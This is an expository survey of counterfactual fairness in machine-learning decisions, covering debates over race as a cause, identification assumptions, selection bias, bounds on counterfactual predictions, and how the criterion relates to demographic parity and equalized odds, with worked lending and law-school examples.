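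Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that counterfactual fairness requires treating race as a biological trait, a view they reject as outdated. Sceptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists, as Kasirzadeh and Smart present them, keep the concept of race to fight injustice, and it arguably cannot be varied apart from that purpose.

This reasoning is too hasty, because a person can have or lack a socially created status, such as citizenship. Weinberger's example is the authenticity of a painting. Authenticity raises a painting's price only because of how people value art, but the painting is authentic or forged regardless of its label.

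Under the standard definition of counterfactual fairness, the applicant's neighbourhood and credit score change along with race, so Kasirzadeh and Smart are wrong when they also describe it as keeping everything else about a person the same. Their better question is how we know what does not depend on race, since the model holds that fixed. They want designers to state their answer, along with what they take race to be and why they chose one comparison over another.

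### Narrower changes

Defenders of causal methods have mostly responded by considering narrower changes than a different life altogether. In the mortgage example, each of these changes gives a different counterfactual score and therefore a different fairness criterion.

| What changes | What stays the same | Bank's score (actually 665) | What a fair score may not depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race from birth, with its consequences | U₁ and U₂ | 720 | P, or N and X except as evidence about U₁ and U₂ |
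| Perceived race only | N and X | 680 | P |
| Neighbourhood and schooling only, with their consequences | P and U₂ | 705 | N, or X except as evidence about U₂ |

A bank that used only the credit score would satisfy the second criterion but fail the other two. An automated system that never receives a name, photograph or other sign of race automatically satisfies the second criterion, no matter how much race has shaped the rest of the file.

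James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers study the decision-maker instead of the applicant. As Kohler-Hausmann explains their method, the treatment is the race the decision-maker perceives, and it occurs at the moment of perception. Everything the applicant brings to the encounter comes earlier, so an analyst may hold it fixed.

Résumé experiments work in a similar way. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers otherwise similar résumés under names such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington, and the names affected how often employers called back.

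The choice of moment affects what counts as discrimination. In a case about a North Carolina sheriff's office, an expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms to see whether deputies treated Latino drivers differently after stopping them. One of the judge's objections was that the analysis did not control for how drivers responded to the police. Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, the analyst should not control for this response, because it comes after the deputy has seen the driver and may be a reaction to discrimination.

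Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their approach requires excusing the decision-maker from responsibility for earlier events. That may be reasonable for a loan officer, but it leaves out the influences on schooling and credit history that counterfactual fairness was meant to capture.

Kohler-Hausmann doubts that even perceived race can vary by itself. The same qualification can mean something different to employers depending on who holds it, so they do not see a neutral set of qualifications and then add race. Kohler-Hausmann still values résumé experiments, but thinks they reveal discrimination because we already believe employers should treat these candidates alike, not because they isolate an effect of race.

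The dispute matters for the law. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024) reports that most causal inference researchers now define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. These researchers commonly equate this effect with "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. If the two are the same, studies of the effect of perceived race could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court.

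**Components of race.** In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow described race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which researchers can change, such as a person's name, dialect or neighbourhood. The fairness criterion then becomes a separate requirement for each component someone decides to test. Weinberger objects that this view does not explain how Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names for their résumé experiment. They left out the disproportionately African-American names Maurice and Jerome because people in a survey did not recognise them as such. A name matters in the experiment because employers infer race from it, so Weinberger considers it a proxy for race and not a part of it.

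Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson wrote in 2014 that no reasonable hypothetical intervention on race exists. They proposed instead to consider interventions on modifiable factors that lie between race and the outcome, such as family and neighbourhood circumstances. In their account, the race coefficient in a suitable regression gives the health gap that would remain if Black people had the same distribution of these circumstances as White people.

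In the mortgage example, the average bank score is 625 for Black applicants and 680 for White applicants. If each Black applicant received a value of N drawn at random from the White distribution, the Black average would rise to 665 and the gap would shrink from 55 points to 15. This calculation requires no view about who an individual would have been with another race, but it doesn't show whether the bank treated any particular applicant fairly. The constructivist objection fully applies here because the intervention changes a whole group's circumstances. Kohler-Hausmann asks why race should affect health in the same way in a society that had changed so much.

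### Signals and their limits

Weinberger keeps race in the causal model and changes only the signals that reveal it. An experimenter gives each signal the value it would normally have if the person's race were different. Kohler-Hausmann had imagined a society in which Royals wear purple capes and others must step off the pavement for them. An anthropologist who studied only the effects of capes would miss that people are deferring to royalty. Weinberger agrees, but adds that putting a cape on a commoner is still a good test of whether people treat Royals differently. Researchers can also block a signal, as in a study that compared the racial make-up of police stops by day and by night, on the assumption that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark.

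This approach treats race and perceived race differently. It implies that an employer who rejects a White candidate because they mistakenly believe the candidate is Black has not racially discriminated against the candidate. Weinberger calls this implication potentially controversial.

This approach also stops working when there are too many signals. After the 2016 US presidential debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, researchers had actors of the opposite sex restage it, copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than they had liked the original, partly because he smiled so much. That does not rule out sexism, since people may read a smile differently on a man. A better test might change the smile too, but then it is hard to say which gestures should stay. Weinberger concludes that the question has no clear causal meaning once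 the list of signals to change becomes open-ended, and that it works best for specific decisions in well-defined settings.

Changing only the applicant's name, as on a résumé, tests very little in a lending model that uses hundreds of features if the applicant's address still reveals their race. If the analyst also changes the address and everything that depends on it, the test again comes closer to imagining an applicant who has lived a different life. Weinberger says that leaving qualifications unchanged already relies on the moral assumption that employers may take them into account.

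Silva compares the calculations in path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness to overriding the protected attribute on a job application and letting the change affect only part of the content. The résumé experiment is then the special case that tests only the path through perception. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes that path-specific methods still begin by switching race at the top of the diagram, so the constructivist objection still applies to them.

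Silva is impatient with that objection and calls one version of it an "old favorite zombie". In this version, no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause, because race has many constitutive aspects and no single intervention obviously controls them all. The résumé experiments show that this conclusion does not follow, since employers responded to a name whether or not anyone could change the other aspects of race. But Silva's short footnote does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's separate argument that changing one aspect can alter what the others mean.

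## What must be assumed to compute a counterfactual from observed data?

Even if it makes sense to ask how someone would have fared with another race or sex, we have to work out the answer from data, and the data can be consistent with every possible answer. Suppose a fair coin toss sets each person's U to 0 or 1, regardless of their group S. In world A, everyone's feature is X = U. In world B, X = U for people with S = 0 and X = 1 − U for people with S = 1.

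As with the two banks in the first section, neither a survey nor an experiment could distinguish these worlds, because half of each group has X = 1 in both. Yet the prediction Ŷ = X is fair in world A, while in world B it would flip for everyone if their group were different.

No data can distinguish between the two worlds. To see why, let X₀ be the value a person's feature would have with S = 0, and X₁ its value with S = 1.

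| X₀ | X₁ | Share of people in world A | Share of people in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

We observe either X₀ or X₁ for each person, never both. With enough people, we can learn the distributions of X₀ and X₁, but not which values belong to the same person. Every pairing consistent with those distributions fits the data equally well, so in some cases the share of people whose prediction would flip could be anything from 0 to 100%.

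The same problem arises when X can take any value, as Silva shows with normal distributions. Let X₀ average 0 and X₁ average 1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If someone with S = 0 and X = 2 had instead had S = 1, their X would have averaged 1 + 2ρ, which is 3 if ρ = 1 and 1 if ρ = 0. The equation X = S + U from the red-car example implies ρ = 1, and the predictor X − S is fair only because of this. If ρ were 0, changing this person's S to 1 would lower their prediction from 2 to an average of 0.

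No experiment can reveal ρ. The statistician Philip Dawid has called counterfactual assumptions metaphysical for this sort of reason. Silva also dislikes using counterfactuals unnecessarily, but adds that even Dawid accepts that some questions need them.

### The assumptions that close the gap

Analysts usually get to a single answer by making five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it provides | Can data test it? |
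|---|---|---|
| A known causal diagram | Tells us which features would change with S | Partly. Data can contradict a diagram, but several diagrams often fit equally well |
| No unmeasured confounding of S | Lets us treat differences between comparable groups as effects of S | Not with observational data alone. Random assignment would guarantee it, but nobody can assign race or sex |
| No selection | Lets us apply what holds in the population to the cases in the data | Outside data can sometimes refute it but cannot confirm it |
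| Overlap between groups | Ensures that people with the same unaffected features exist in both groups, so that there is someone to compare | Yes, by counting |
| Equations from which we can recover U | Links one person's values in the two worlds | Only some of its consequences |

The first four assumptions give the distributions of X₀ and X₁ separately, which is enough to say what would happen to a group. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) explains that, without hidden confounding, these distributions are easy to identify, but their joint distribution can only be bounded. The fifth assumption specifies how X₀ and X₁ are related.

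The assumption about how X depends on S and U usually takes one of two forms. In an additive equation, X = f(S) + U, a change in S shifts everyone's X by the same amount. A monotone equation requires only that X rise with U in each group, so that people keep their rank. Suppose credit scores are normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 50 for S = 0, and a mean of 560 and a standard deviation of 80 for S = 1. An applicant with S = 1 and a score of 640 is one standard deviation above their group's mean. Under the monotone equation, this applicant would have kept the same rank with S = 0 and scored 650. Under the additive equation, they would have scored 680, because the group means differ by 40 points.

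Data can rule out the additive equation here, because that equation requires the same spread in both groups. But data can't show that people would keep their rank, for the same reason that they can't separate worlds A and B, so we have to assume it. In the coin example, assuming that S = 1 never lowers anyone's X would leave only world A. Nobody could then have X₀ = 1 and X₁ = 0, and since the value 1 is equally common for X₀ and X₁, nobody could have X₀ = 0 and X₁ = 1 either.

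A more flexible model has the same problem. *VACA* (Sánchez-Martin, Rateike and Valera, 2022) takes the causal diagram as given, assumes that there are no hidden confounders, and trains a neural network to learn the equations without fixing their form in advance. The paper points out that analysts generally cannot test assumptions about that form. The network infers a hidden variable for each observed one and carries it over to the counterfactual world, but this variable need not match the true background factor. Worlds A and B would produce the same training data, so the network's answers would be wrong in at least one of them.

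### Who gets into the data

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, object to the assumptions about confounding and selection. Most causal models in the fairness literature assume that the background factors are independent of one another and that nothing in the diagram causes S. Together these imply that if the men in the data had been women, they would have looked, as a group, just like the women in the data. In a drug trial, randomisation ensures that the treated and untreated groups are comparable in this way. For law-school applicants, the assumptions mean, among other things, that every man who applied would still have gone to college and taken the entrance exam if he had been born female. In the 1950s, when many women had poor access to higher education, that would almost certainly have been false for most men at college.

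In this invented example, an analyst who sees only applicants gets the effect of sex on exam scores wrong. Talent U is 1, 2 or 3, with each value equally common among men and women, and everyone's score is 150 + 5U, so sex has no effect on scores. Men apply if their U is at least 2, but women, whom society discourages from a legal career, apply only if theirs is 3. Male applicants then average 162.5 and female applicants 165. An analyst who fits an additive model to the applicants will conclude that being male lowers a score by 2.5 points. A predictor that corrects for this will rank a man with 165 above a woman with 165, although they are equally talented and only she faced an obstacle.

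The cause is the collider problem from the first section. Sex and talent both affect who applies, so they are associated among applicants even though they are independent in the population. Fawkes and colleagues prove that a model of the usual kind can have the right counterfactuals only if X₀ and X₁ are independent of S among the people in the data. If this condition holds in the whole population, it also holds in a census or a random sample. In any other sample, the influences on selection would have to cancel out exactly, which is hard to argue for. For race, Fawkes and colleagues do not accept the condition even in the whole population, because a child's race is associated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood.

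They also found a way to refute the condition for sex. Suppose women are 0.475 times as likely as men to be in a data set. Under the condition, each woman's chance of inclusion must be 0.475 times what it would have been if she were a man. Her chance as a man cannot exceed 1, so the condition is false if any woman's actual chance exceeds 0.475.

The Adult data set, which fairness researchers often use to test methods for predicting income, fails this check. It comes from 1994 US census records and includes everyone in them who meets certain criteria, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman who meets the criteria therefore has a probability of 1 of being included, well above 0.475. Passing the check would not be good evidence that the condition holds.

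Fawkes and colleagues use the law-school applicant with a disability, described earlier, to argue that the usual models can be plainly unfair. Anyone who manages to apply despite such a disability is probably exceptional and would have been an outstanding candidate without it. A model fitted to applicants would instead match this person with an average applicant who has no disability.

Silva finds this puzzling, because a predictor that averages each applicant's two scores, as in the earlier example, can recognise such a candidate. The analyst only has to assume in the model that the disability never raises a score. An applicant with the disability then never ranks below an applicant without it who has the same score.

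This reply supports the criterion but not the usual way of estimating it. Silva starts from each applicant's two scores, while Fawkes and colleagues doubt that anyone can obtain the second score from data on applicants. Silva's kind of constraint can help. In the talent example, ruling out any advantage from being female would reduce the false effect of 2.5 points to zero, but it would not reveal the size of a real disadvantage. The two sides largely agree about selection. Silva recommends Fawkes and colleagues' paper and says it could have gone further, since changes in who enters the data can also make a predictor less accurate once it is in use.

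### Disagreement about the model

If experts cannot agree on a causal model, one can ask for a predictor that is fair under all of their models, but exact fairness then soon becomes impossible. Suppose one expert believes X = S + U and another believes X = 3S + U. A person with S = 1 and X = 5 would have had an X of 4 with S = 0 according to the first expert, and 2 according to the second. A predictor that is fair under both models must therefore make the same prediction for people with S = 0 whether their X is 4 or 2. The same argument applies to any two values that are 2 apart, so a prediction that never falls as X rises must be the same for everyone.

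Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, therefore settle for approximate fairness, which lets a prediction change by up to a small amount ε. They fit each candidate model, use it to generate everyone's counterfactual features, and train a predictor to minimise

average prediction error + λ × (sum over models of the average of max(0, |Ŷ − Ŷ′| − ε))

Ŷ′ is the prediction from a person's counterfactual features under the model in question. The penalty is zero if the prediction changes by no more than ε. The weight λ is the smallest that keeps all the changes within this limit. If the features don't determine U exactly, the limit only has to hold with high probability.

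With our two experts, the predictor w(X − 2S) changes by w under either model. If ε is 0.5, w can be at most 0.5, so the predictor can make only limited use of X. With only one expert's model, w could take any value, given a different correction for S. The disagreement therefore reduces accuracy even if one expert is right.

A reviewer of this NeurIPS paper asked how anyone would obtain the list of candidate models. Causal discovery algorithms are one source. They look for variables that become independent once others are held fixed, and work out which diagrams could produce that pattern. Several diagrams often fit the same pattern. For example, if A and C are associated but become independent once B is held fixed, the diagram might be A → B → C, A ← B ← C or A ← B → C.

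*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Wei and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build a predictor without choosing among such diagrams. The method sorts features by whether S affects them in all of the remaining diagrams, some of them, or none. A predictor that uses only features S affects in none of the diagrams is certain to be fair, provided the true diagram is among them. Adding features that S affects in only some diagrams improves accuracy but may make the predictor unfair. The paper also proves that there are no such uncertain features if we know that nothing in the diagram causes S. That assumption is often reasonable for sex, which education and salary cannot affect.

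The method assumes that there are no hidden confounders and no selection, because causal discovery algorithms work poorly otherwise. For example, if selection makes sex and talent correlated among law-school applicants, an algorithm may draw an arrow between them that does not exist in the population.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, measure how much the choice of diagram affects an audit of an existing classifier. They resample the data many times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample and collect every diagram that fits. For each diagram they fit equations, generate counterfactuals and calculate how many of the classifier's decisions would switch, which gives a range of switch rates instead of a single figure. They also report how much the diagrams' arrows differ, on a scale from 0, where each possible arrow is always present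 or always absent, to 1, where each is present half the time.

On 1,000 synthetic cases with a sensitive attribute S and two features, the procedure produced 327 diagrams (counting repeats) and a disagreement of 0.77 when it used no background knowledge. Specifying that S comes before both features reduced the number of diagrams to 109 and the disagreement to 0.37. For a logistic regression, the average variance of a person's score across diagrams fell from 0.0126 to 0.0006.

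But a stable answer can still be wrong. When Valério and colleagues instead forbade any arrow from S to the first feature, the variance fell further, to 0.0001, and the measured switch rates fell too, even though the diagrams disagreed more about the arrows overall (0.54). In every diagram the first feature kept its actual value when S changed, which made the scores more stable whether or not the restriction was true. The ranges also leave out uncertainty about U, which the researchers chose to calculate as an exact value. *Causal Humility* (2026) argues more generally that a fairness claim may sound more certain than the assumptions behind it are.

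### Hidden common causes

Sensitivity analysis measures how much hidden confounding it would take to change a conclusion. Suppose the average X is 2 points higher among drivers with S = 1, and an analyst suspects that a hidden common cause of S and X accounts for up to half of this gap. If so, S raises X by between 1 and 2 points, and a driver with S = 1 and X = 5 would have had an X of between 3 and 4 with S = 0. The data cannot narrow this range, but people who know the subject can judge whether that much confounding is plausible.

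*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to additive models with several features. It compares the analyst's model with one in which hidden causes link the features.

1. Fit the analyst's model, in which the features' error terms are independent, and train a fair predictor on the estimated errors.
2. Fit the model again, this time supposing that the error terms are correlated to a chosen degree.
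3. Treat this second model as the truth and use it to generate each person's counterfactual features.
4. Estimate the errors for these counterfactual features with the first model, predict again, and record the squared change in the prediction.

The average of these squared changes measures how unfair the predictor would be if the second model were true. The analyst sets a limit on the correlations and looks for the greatest unfairness possible within it. With two features, this worst case is at the limit, but with more features a computer has to search for it.

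In the law-school data, the measured unfairness rose noticeably as soon as the correlation between the errors for college grades and exam scores moved away from zero. It grew slowly between correlations of about 0.1 and 0.9, then rose faster above that. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first rise and that numerical instability caused the last. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service. There, they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, with race as the sensitive attribute.

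In both data sets, two ordinary predictors, one with access to race and one without, had worse unfairness scores than the fair predictor at every level of correlation. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that a fair predictor is still the better choice under heavy confounding. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because they scored the fair predictor by how much its predictions would change with race, but scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's. The correlations in these experiments also link only the features with one another, so they do not cover a hidden common cause of race and the features, the kind of confounding that Fawkes and colleagues worry about most.

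### Bounds

Even if we know the complete diagram and there is no hidden confounding or selection, we cannot tell world A from world B without assuming a form for the equations. *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) shows which fairness questions have an exact answer in this situation and bounds the answers to the rest.

The answer depends on how much we specify about the person. Let Z be the features we specify, W the features that S does not affect and M the features that it does. If Z includes nothing from M, then for a person with S = s,

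P(Ŷ_{S←s′} = y | S = s, Z = z) = Σ_w P(w | s, z) P(Ŷ = y | s′, w)

The sum runs over the possible values w of the unaffected features. For each w, we look up how the predictor treats people in the other group with that value, then average the results, weighting each w by how common it is among people like this one. We can estimate every term on the right-hand side from data.

For example, let W be age and M a credit rating, either high or low. Among applicants of a given age, 40% of those with S = 1 have a high rating, compared with 70% of those with S = 0. In both groups, a bank approves 90% of applicants with a high rating and 20% of those with a low one. If we condition only on age, an applicant with S = 1 has an approval chance of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%. With S = 0, it would have been 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%.

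Suppose we also specify that this applicant's rating is low. Their actual chance is 20%. To find the counterfactual one, we need to know how likely a person with a low rating under S = 1 is to have a high rating under S = 0. That depends on how one person's values in the two worlds go together, as in the coin example, and no data set records both. If Z includes features from M, Wu and colleagues can therefore give only bounds:

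Σ_w P(w | s, z) min_m P(Ŷ = y | s′, w, m) ≤ P(Ŷ_{S←s′} = y | S = s, Z = z) ≤ Σ_w P(w | s, z) max_m P(Ŷ = y | s′, w, m)

The minimum and maximum are taken over all values m that the affected features in Z could have. For our applicant, they give a counterfactual approval chance between 20% and 90%, so the bank may be treating this person perfectly fairly or very unfairly.

Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) extend this result to partly known diagrams in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*. The quantity is identifiable if S affects none of the specified features in any diagram that fits the data. Otherwise, they calculate the bounds for each set of features that S might affect and keep the extremes. This requires only the part of the diagram around S.

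Individual fairness usually falls in the second case. The original definition of counterfactual fairness conditions on everything recorded about a person, so the counterfactual can be computed exactly only if S affects none of it. When S is race or sex, schooling, income and credit history are all possible effects. Resolving every uncertain arrow in the causal graph would not help, because definite and possible effects of S both prevent identification. *PC-Fairness* (2019) describes this lack of identifiability as a critical barrier to using causal fairness criteria in practice.

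Su and colleagues tested their bounds on an invented model with 20 variables, for which they could calculate the true difference between counterfactual and actual predictions. They specified two features, which gave four combinations of values.

| Combination | Lower bound | True difference | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.446 |
| 2 | −0.098 | −0.055 | 0.188 |
| 3 | −0.023 | 0.211 | 0.232 |
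| 4 | −0.102 | 0.146 | 0.197 |

The bounds contain the true value in all four cases, but in three they also contain zero, so an auditor who had only the bounds could not tell whether the predictor was unfair.

Su and colleagues regard the width of their bounds as unavoidable uncertainty, but in the credit example the group rates alone give a tighter lower bound. With S = 0, 70% of people would have a high rating. The people who have a high rating under S = 1 can account for at most 40 of those 70 percentage points, so at least 30 must come from the 60% who have a low rating. A person with a low rating therefore has at least a 50% chance of having a high one with S = 0, which raises the lower bound from 20% to 55%. If we also assume that S = 0 never lowers a rating, the chance is exactly 50% and the answer is exactly 55%.

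Both teams also use their bounds to repair a trained predictor, adjusting its outputs to minimize prediction errors while keeping the worst-case difference within a limit, such as 5 percentage points. This limit is very restrictive if we specify everything about each person. An applicant's approval chance could then differ by at most 5 points from that of anyone in the other group with the same unaffected features, however different their credit ratings. The predictor could hardly use the rating, which comes close to the ban on effects of S that the bounds were meant to avoid.

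Wu and colleagues' results for the Adult data fit this reasoning. Their variables were age, education, marital status and type of employer, with sex as the sensitive attribute. An ordinary logistic regression predicted income correctly for 77.2% of people in the test data. The repaired version was correct for 69.5%, not much better than the 66.9% for a predictor that used only features unaffected by sex. The true differences may still lie outside the bounds, because the Adult data fail Fawkes and colleagues' check.

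Assuming additive equations avoids the loss of accuracy but can fail badly. Wu and colleagues also generated data from a known model in which every feature had two values, and trained a logistic regression on error terms estimated with an additive model. The regression always rejected people with one combination of features, but would always have accepted them if S had taken its other value. Two-valued features are hard to model with additive equations, but they are common in records about people.

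*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates bounds on the fairness measure without assuming a single diagram or a form for the equations. If every recorded variable has finitely many categories, finitely many background types can represent every way people could respond to S. The algorithm repeatedly draws a distribution over these types that fits the data, calculates the fairness measure for each draw, and reports the range that contains most of the results. It repeats this for every diagram that a discovery algorithm returns and that is consistent with background knowledge.

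They applied the method to COMPAS, the reoffending score from the first section. Being older directly lowered the score. The gap between African-American and other defendants included a positive component that they call spurious. This component comes from common causes of race and the score, such as birthplace, and would remain even if everyone's race were set to the same value.

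## When does the counterfactual requirement reduce to a statistical one?

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly the same, and offers a proof in each direction and an experiment. If the two were equivalent, an analyst could check counterfactual fairness by comparing two approval rates, with no causal diagram, equations or bounds.

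### From fairness to parity and back

The proof that fairness implies parity assumes that the background factors U are independent of S.

1. Counterfactual fairness means that each person in group s gets a prediction with the same distribution as the one they would have got with S = s′.
2. Averaging over everyone in group s, the group's actual predictions have the same distribution as the predictions it would have got with S = s′.
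3. Because U is independent of S, both groups contain the same mix of background factors. With its attribute changed to s′, group s would therefore get the predictions that group s′ actually gets.
4. The two groups' predictions therefore have the same distribution, which is demographic parity.

Silva accepts this result for the simplest diagram, S → X ← U → Ŷ, but not in general. Step 3 fails if anything else links S to what the predictor uses. For example, a predictor that uses the race of an applicant's mother can be counterfactually fair even though its predictions differ between racial groups. Path-specific versions of the criterion also permit group differences.

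The proof in the other direction starts with any predictor that satisfies parity. Rosenblatt and Witter treat its output as the person's background factor and define a new predictor that returns this factor. Changing S does not change a background factor, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. Parity makes the factor independent of S, as their assumption requires.

The bank from the first section, which approved applicants when U = S, shows the flaw in this construction. It satisfied parity even though every decision depended on S. The construction treats each decision as an attribute the applicant already had, so the bank counts as fair. Rosenblatt and Witter state that they "can build a causal model of our choice". They have therefore proved that every predictor with parity is fair under some causal model, which need not be the true one. Silva calls this error reification, which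 means treating a mathematical construct as a real cause.

### The law-school experiment

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six methods of predicting first-year grades on the law-school data that Kusner and colleagues had used. Three were their versions of the Level 1, 2 and 3 methods, and two were simple baselines that adjust the predictions of an ordinary regression. The first baseline subtracts the group's mean from each person's prediction, divides by the group's standard deviation, and converts the result to the scale of the whole population. The second finds a person's percentile within their group and assigns the value at that percentile in the whole population. To check parity, they tested whether predictions differed among four groups defined by race and sex. A very small p-value is strong evidence of a difference.

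| Method | Error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| "Level 1" | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Baseline: standardize | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Baseline: match percentiles | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the baselines outperform all three causal methods. However, Level 3 is more accurate than either baseline but fails the parity test. Their "Level 1" is fairness through unawareness, which Silva calls diametrically opposite to the original Level 1.

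The test can still provide evidence about Level 3's assumptions. If race and sex were unconfounded and the additive equations were right, the residuals would be independent of both, and so would the predictions. The predictions are not, so at least one of these assumptions is false. But the baselines' success is only weak evidence of counterfactual fairness, because they were built to satisfy parity.

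Rosenblatt and Witter add that a fair method should preserve the ranking of people within a group. Among 40 randomly chosen Black men, the baselines produced the same ranking as ordinary regression, while the causal methods produced very different ones. Silva replies that the baselines preserve the regression's ranking by construction, and that this ranking is a poor standard. When he repeated the exercise with students' true grades, the regression's ranking agreed only weakly with the ranking by those grades.

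### Why parity is not enough

Silva's counterexample uses the same operation as the first baseline. Suppose again that X₀ and X₁, a person's feature with each value of S, are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and that S is unconfounded. The predictor standardizes X within each group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_S) / σ_S

where μ_S and σ_S are the group's mean and standard deviation. In both groups Ŷ then has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so parity holds exactly. But a person whose score is z would, with the other value of S, have had a score drawn from a normal distribution with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². The two scores are certain to agree only if ρ = 1.

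Suppose a bank approves everyone whose standardized score is above zero, which is half of each group. The share of applicants whose decision would change if S changed is arccos(ρ)/π.

| Correlation ρ | Average counterfactual score of an applicant who scored 1 | Applicants whose decision would change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | −1 | 100% |

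The bank's records would look the same in every row.

Parity implies counterfactual fairness under strong enough assumptions. If X = S + U, with U independent of S, and the predictor is a weighted sum of X and S, parity forces the S terms to cancel and leaves a multiple of U. Silva considers this much less interesting than the original claim, because the result depends mostly on the assumed equation. Even with this equation, parity does not guarantee fairness unless the predictor is restricted to weighted sums. If U is symmetric around zero, a predictor that equals U for one group and −U for the other satisfies parity but changes sign for everyone when S changes.

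Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove more generally that no set of independences limits how often a prediction would change with S. Their method sorts people into four types: always approved, always rejected, approved only with S = 0, and approved only with S = 1. The same method applies to the bank in the first section, which approved 76% of one group and 55% of the other. If S is unconfounded, at least 21% of applicants would have received a different decision with the other value of S, and as many as 69% might have. If the bank then reached parity by approving 76% of both groups, the minimum would fall to zero, but the maximum would still be 48%. At an approval rate of 50% in both groups, the maximum would be 100%.

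A parity test can therefore rule out counterfactual fairness but cannot establish it. Fawkes and Evans also show that when all variables are discrete, the only counterfactually fair functions in almost all causal models are those that use only variables S does not affect. If S affects every feature, only a constant prediction is counterfactually fair. Exceptions require an exact relationship among the probabilities.

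Redefining the counterfactual can make the requirement equivalent to a statistical one again. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) divides the influences on a person's features into a variable V, which stays the same in the counterfactual world, and noise, which is redrawn at random. The noise might include a distracting neighbour who kept a student from finishing homework. With this definition and the paper's causal model, counterfactual fairness becomes demographic parity among people with the same V. Analysts can check this from data if they can compute V, but they must first decide which influences to treat as part of the person and which to treat as luck.

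Even after Silva's reply, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats the original equivalence claim as established. It therefore criticizes counterfactual fairness for the same weaknesses as demographic parity.

### Which independence to look for

Parity is also sometimes the wrong test. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) studied text classifiers whose predictions should not change when an irrelevant attribute of the text changes. This property, which they call counterfactual invariance, amounts to counterfactual fairness when the attribute is race or sex. They worked out the signature of such a predictor, meaning the statistical independence it must show, in different causal situations.

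Let W be the part of the features that S does not affect. A counterfactually invariant predictor can depend only on W, so whether the counterfactual requirement reduces to a statistical one depends on how W and S are related in the data.

Suppose first that the features cause the outcome Y and that a hidden common cause C links Y to S, so the diagram contains the path W → Y ← C → S. Y is a collider on this path, so W and S are independent unless we condition on Y. A fair predictor must therefore satisfy demographic parity. It will usually violate equalized odds, because W and S are associated among people with the same Y.

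If the outcome causes the features instead, the path is W ← Y ← C → S. W and S are then associated only through Y, so the association disappears among people with the same outcome. A fair predictor must satisfy equalized odds and will usually violate parity. The same holds if the features cause the outcome but both the outcome and S influence who enters the data, provided S has no effect on Y through the features.

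*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends this approach to biased records of the outcome and to selection on the features. The table combines the two papers' results.

| What links S and the outcome | Example | Diagram | Signature of a fair predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden common cause | Book buyers write more positive reviews (S) and also mark more reviews as helpful (Y) | W → Y ← C → S | Demographic parity |
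| Biased recording of the outcome | Race affects whether police report and prosecute a crime, but not whether someone commits it | W → true outcome → Y ← S | Demographic parity |
| A common cause, where the outcome shapes the features | A film's rating (Y) shapes the text of a review, and fans of some genres (S) give higher ratings | W ← Y ← C → S | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the outcome | Sick people and people of higher social status are more likely to have laboratory tests | W → Y → Selected ← S | Equalized odds |
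| Selection on the features | A bank has repayment data only for its customers, who differ from other people in race and financial history | Y ← W → Selected ← S | Calibration |

As an example of the last row, suppose that in both groups, 90% of people with a good credit history repay and 50% of people with a bad one do, and that S does not affect credit history. In the bank's records, half of the customers with S = 0 have a good history, compared with 90% of those with S = 1. A predictor that uses only credit history, giving a 90% chance of repayment for a good one and 50% for a bad one, is counterfactually fair and calibrated in both groups.

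If the bank approves everyone with a good history, it approves 50% of one group and 90% of the other, so parity fails. Among customers who would repay, the approval rates are 64% and 94%, so equalized odds fails too. An auditor who applied either criterion would wrongly conclude that the predictor was unfair.

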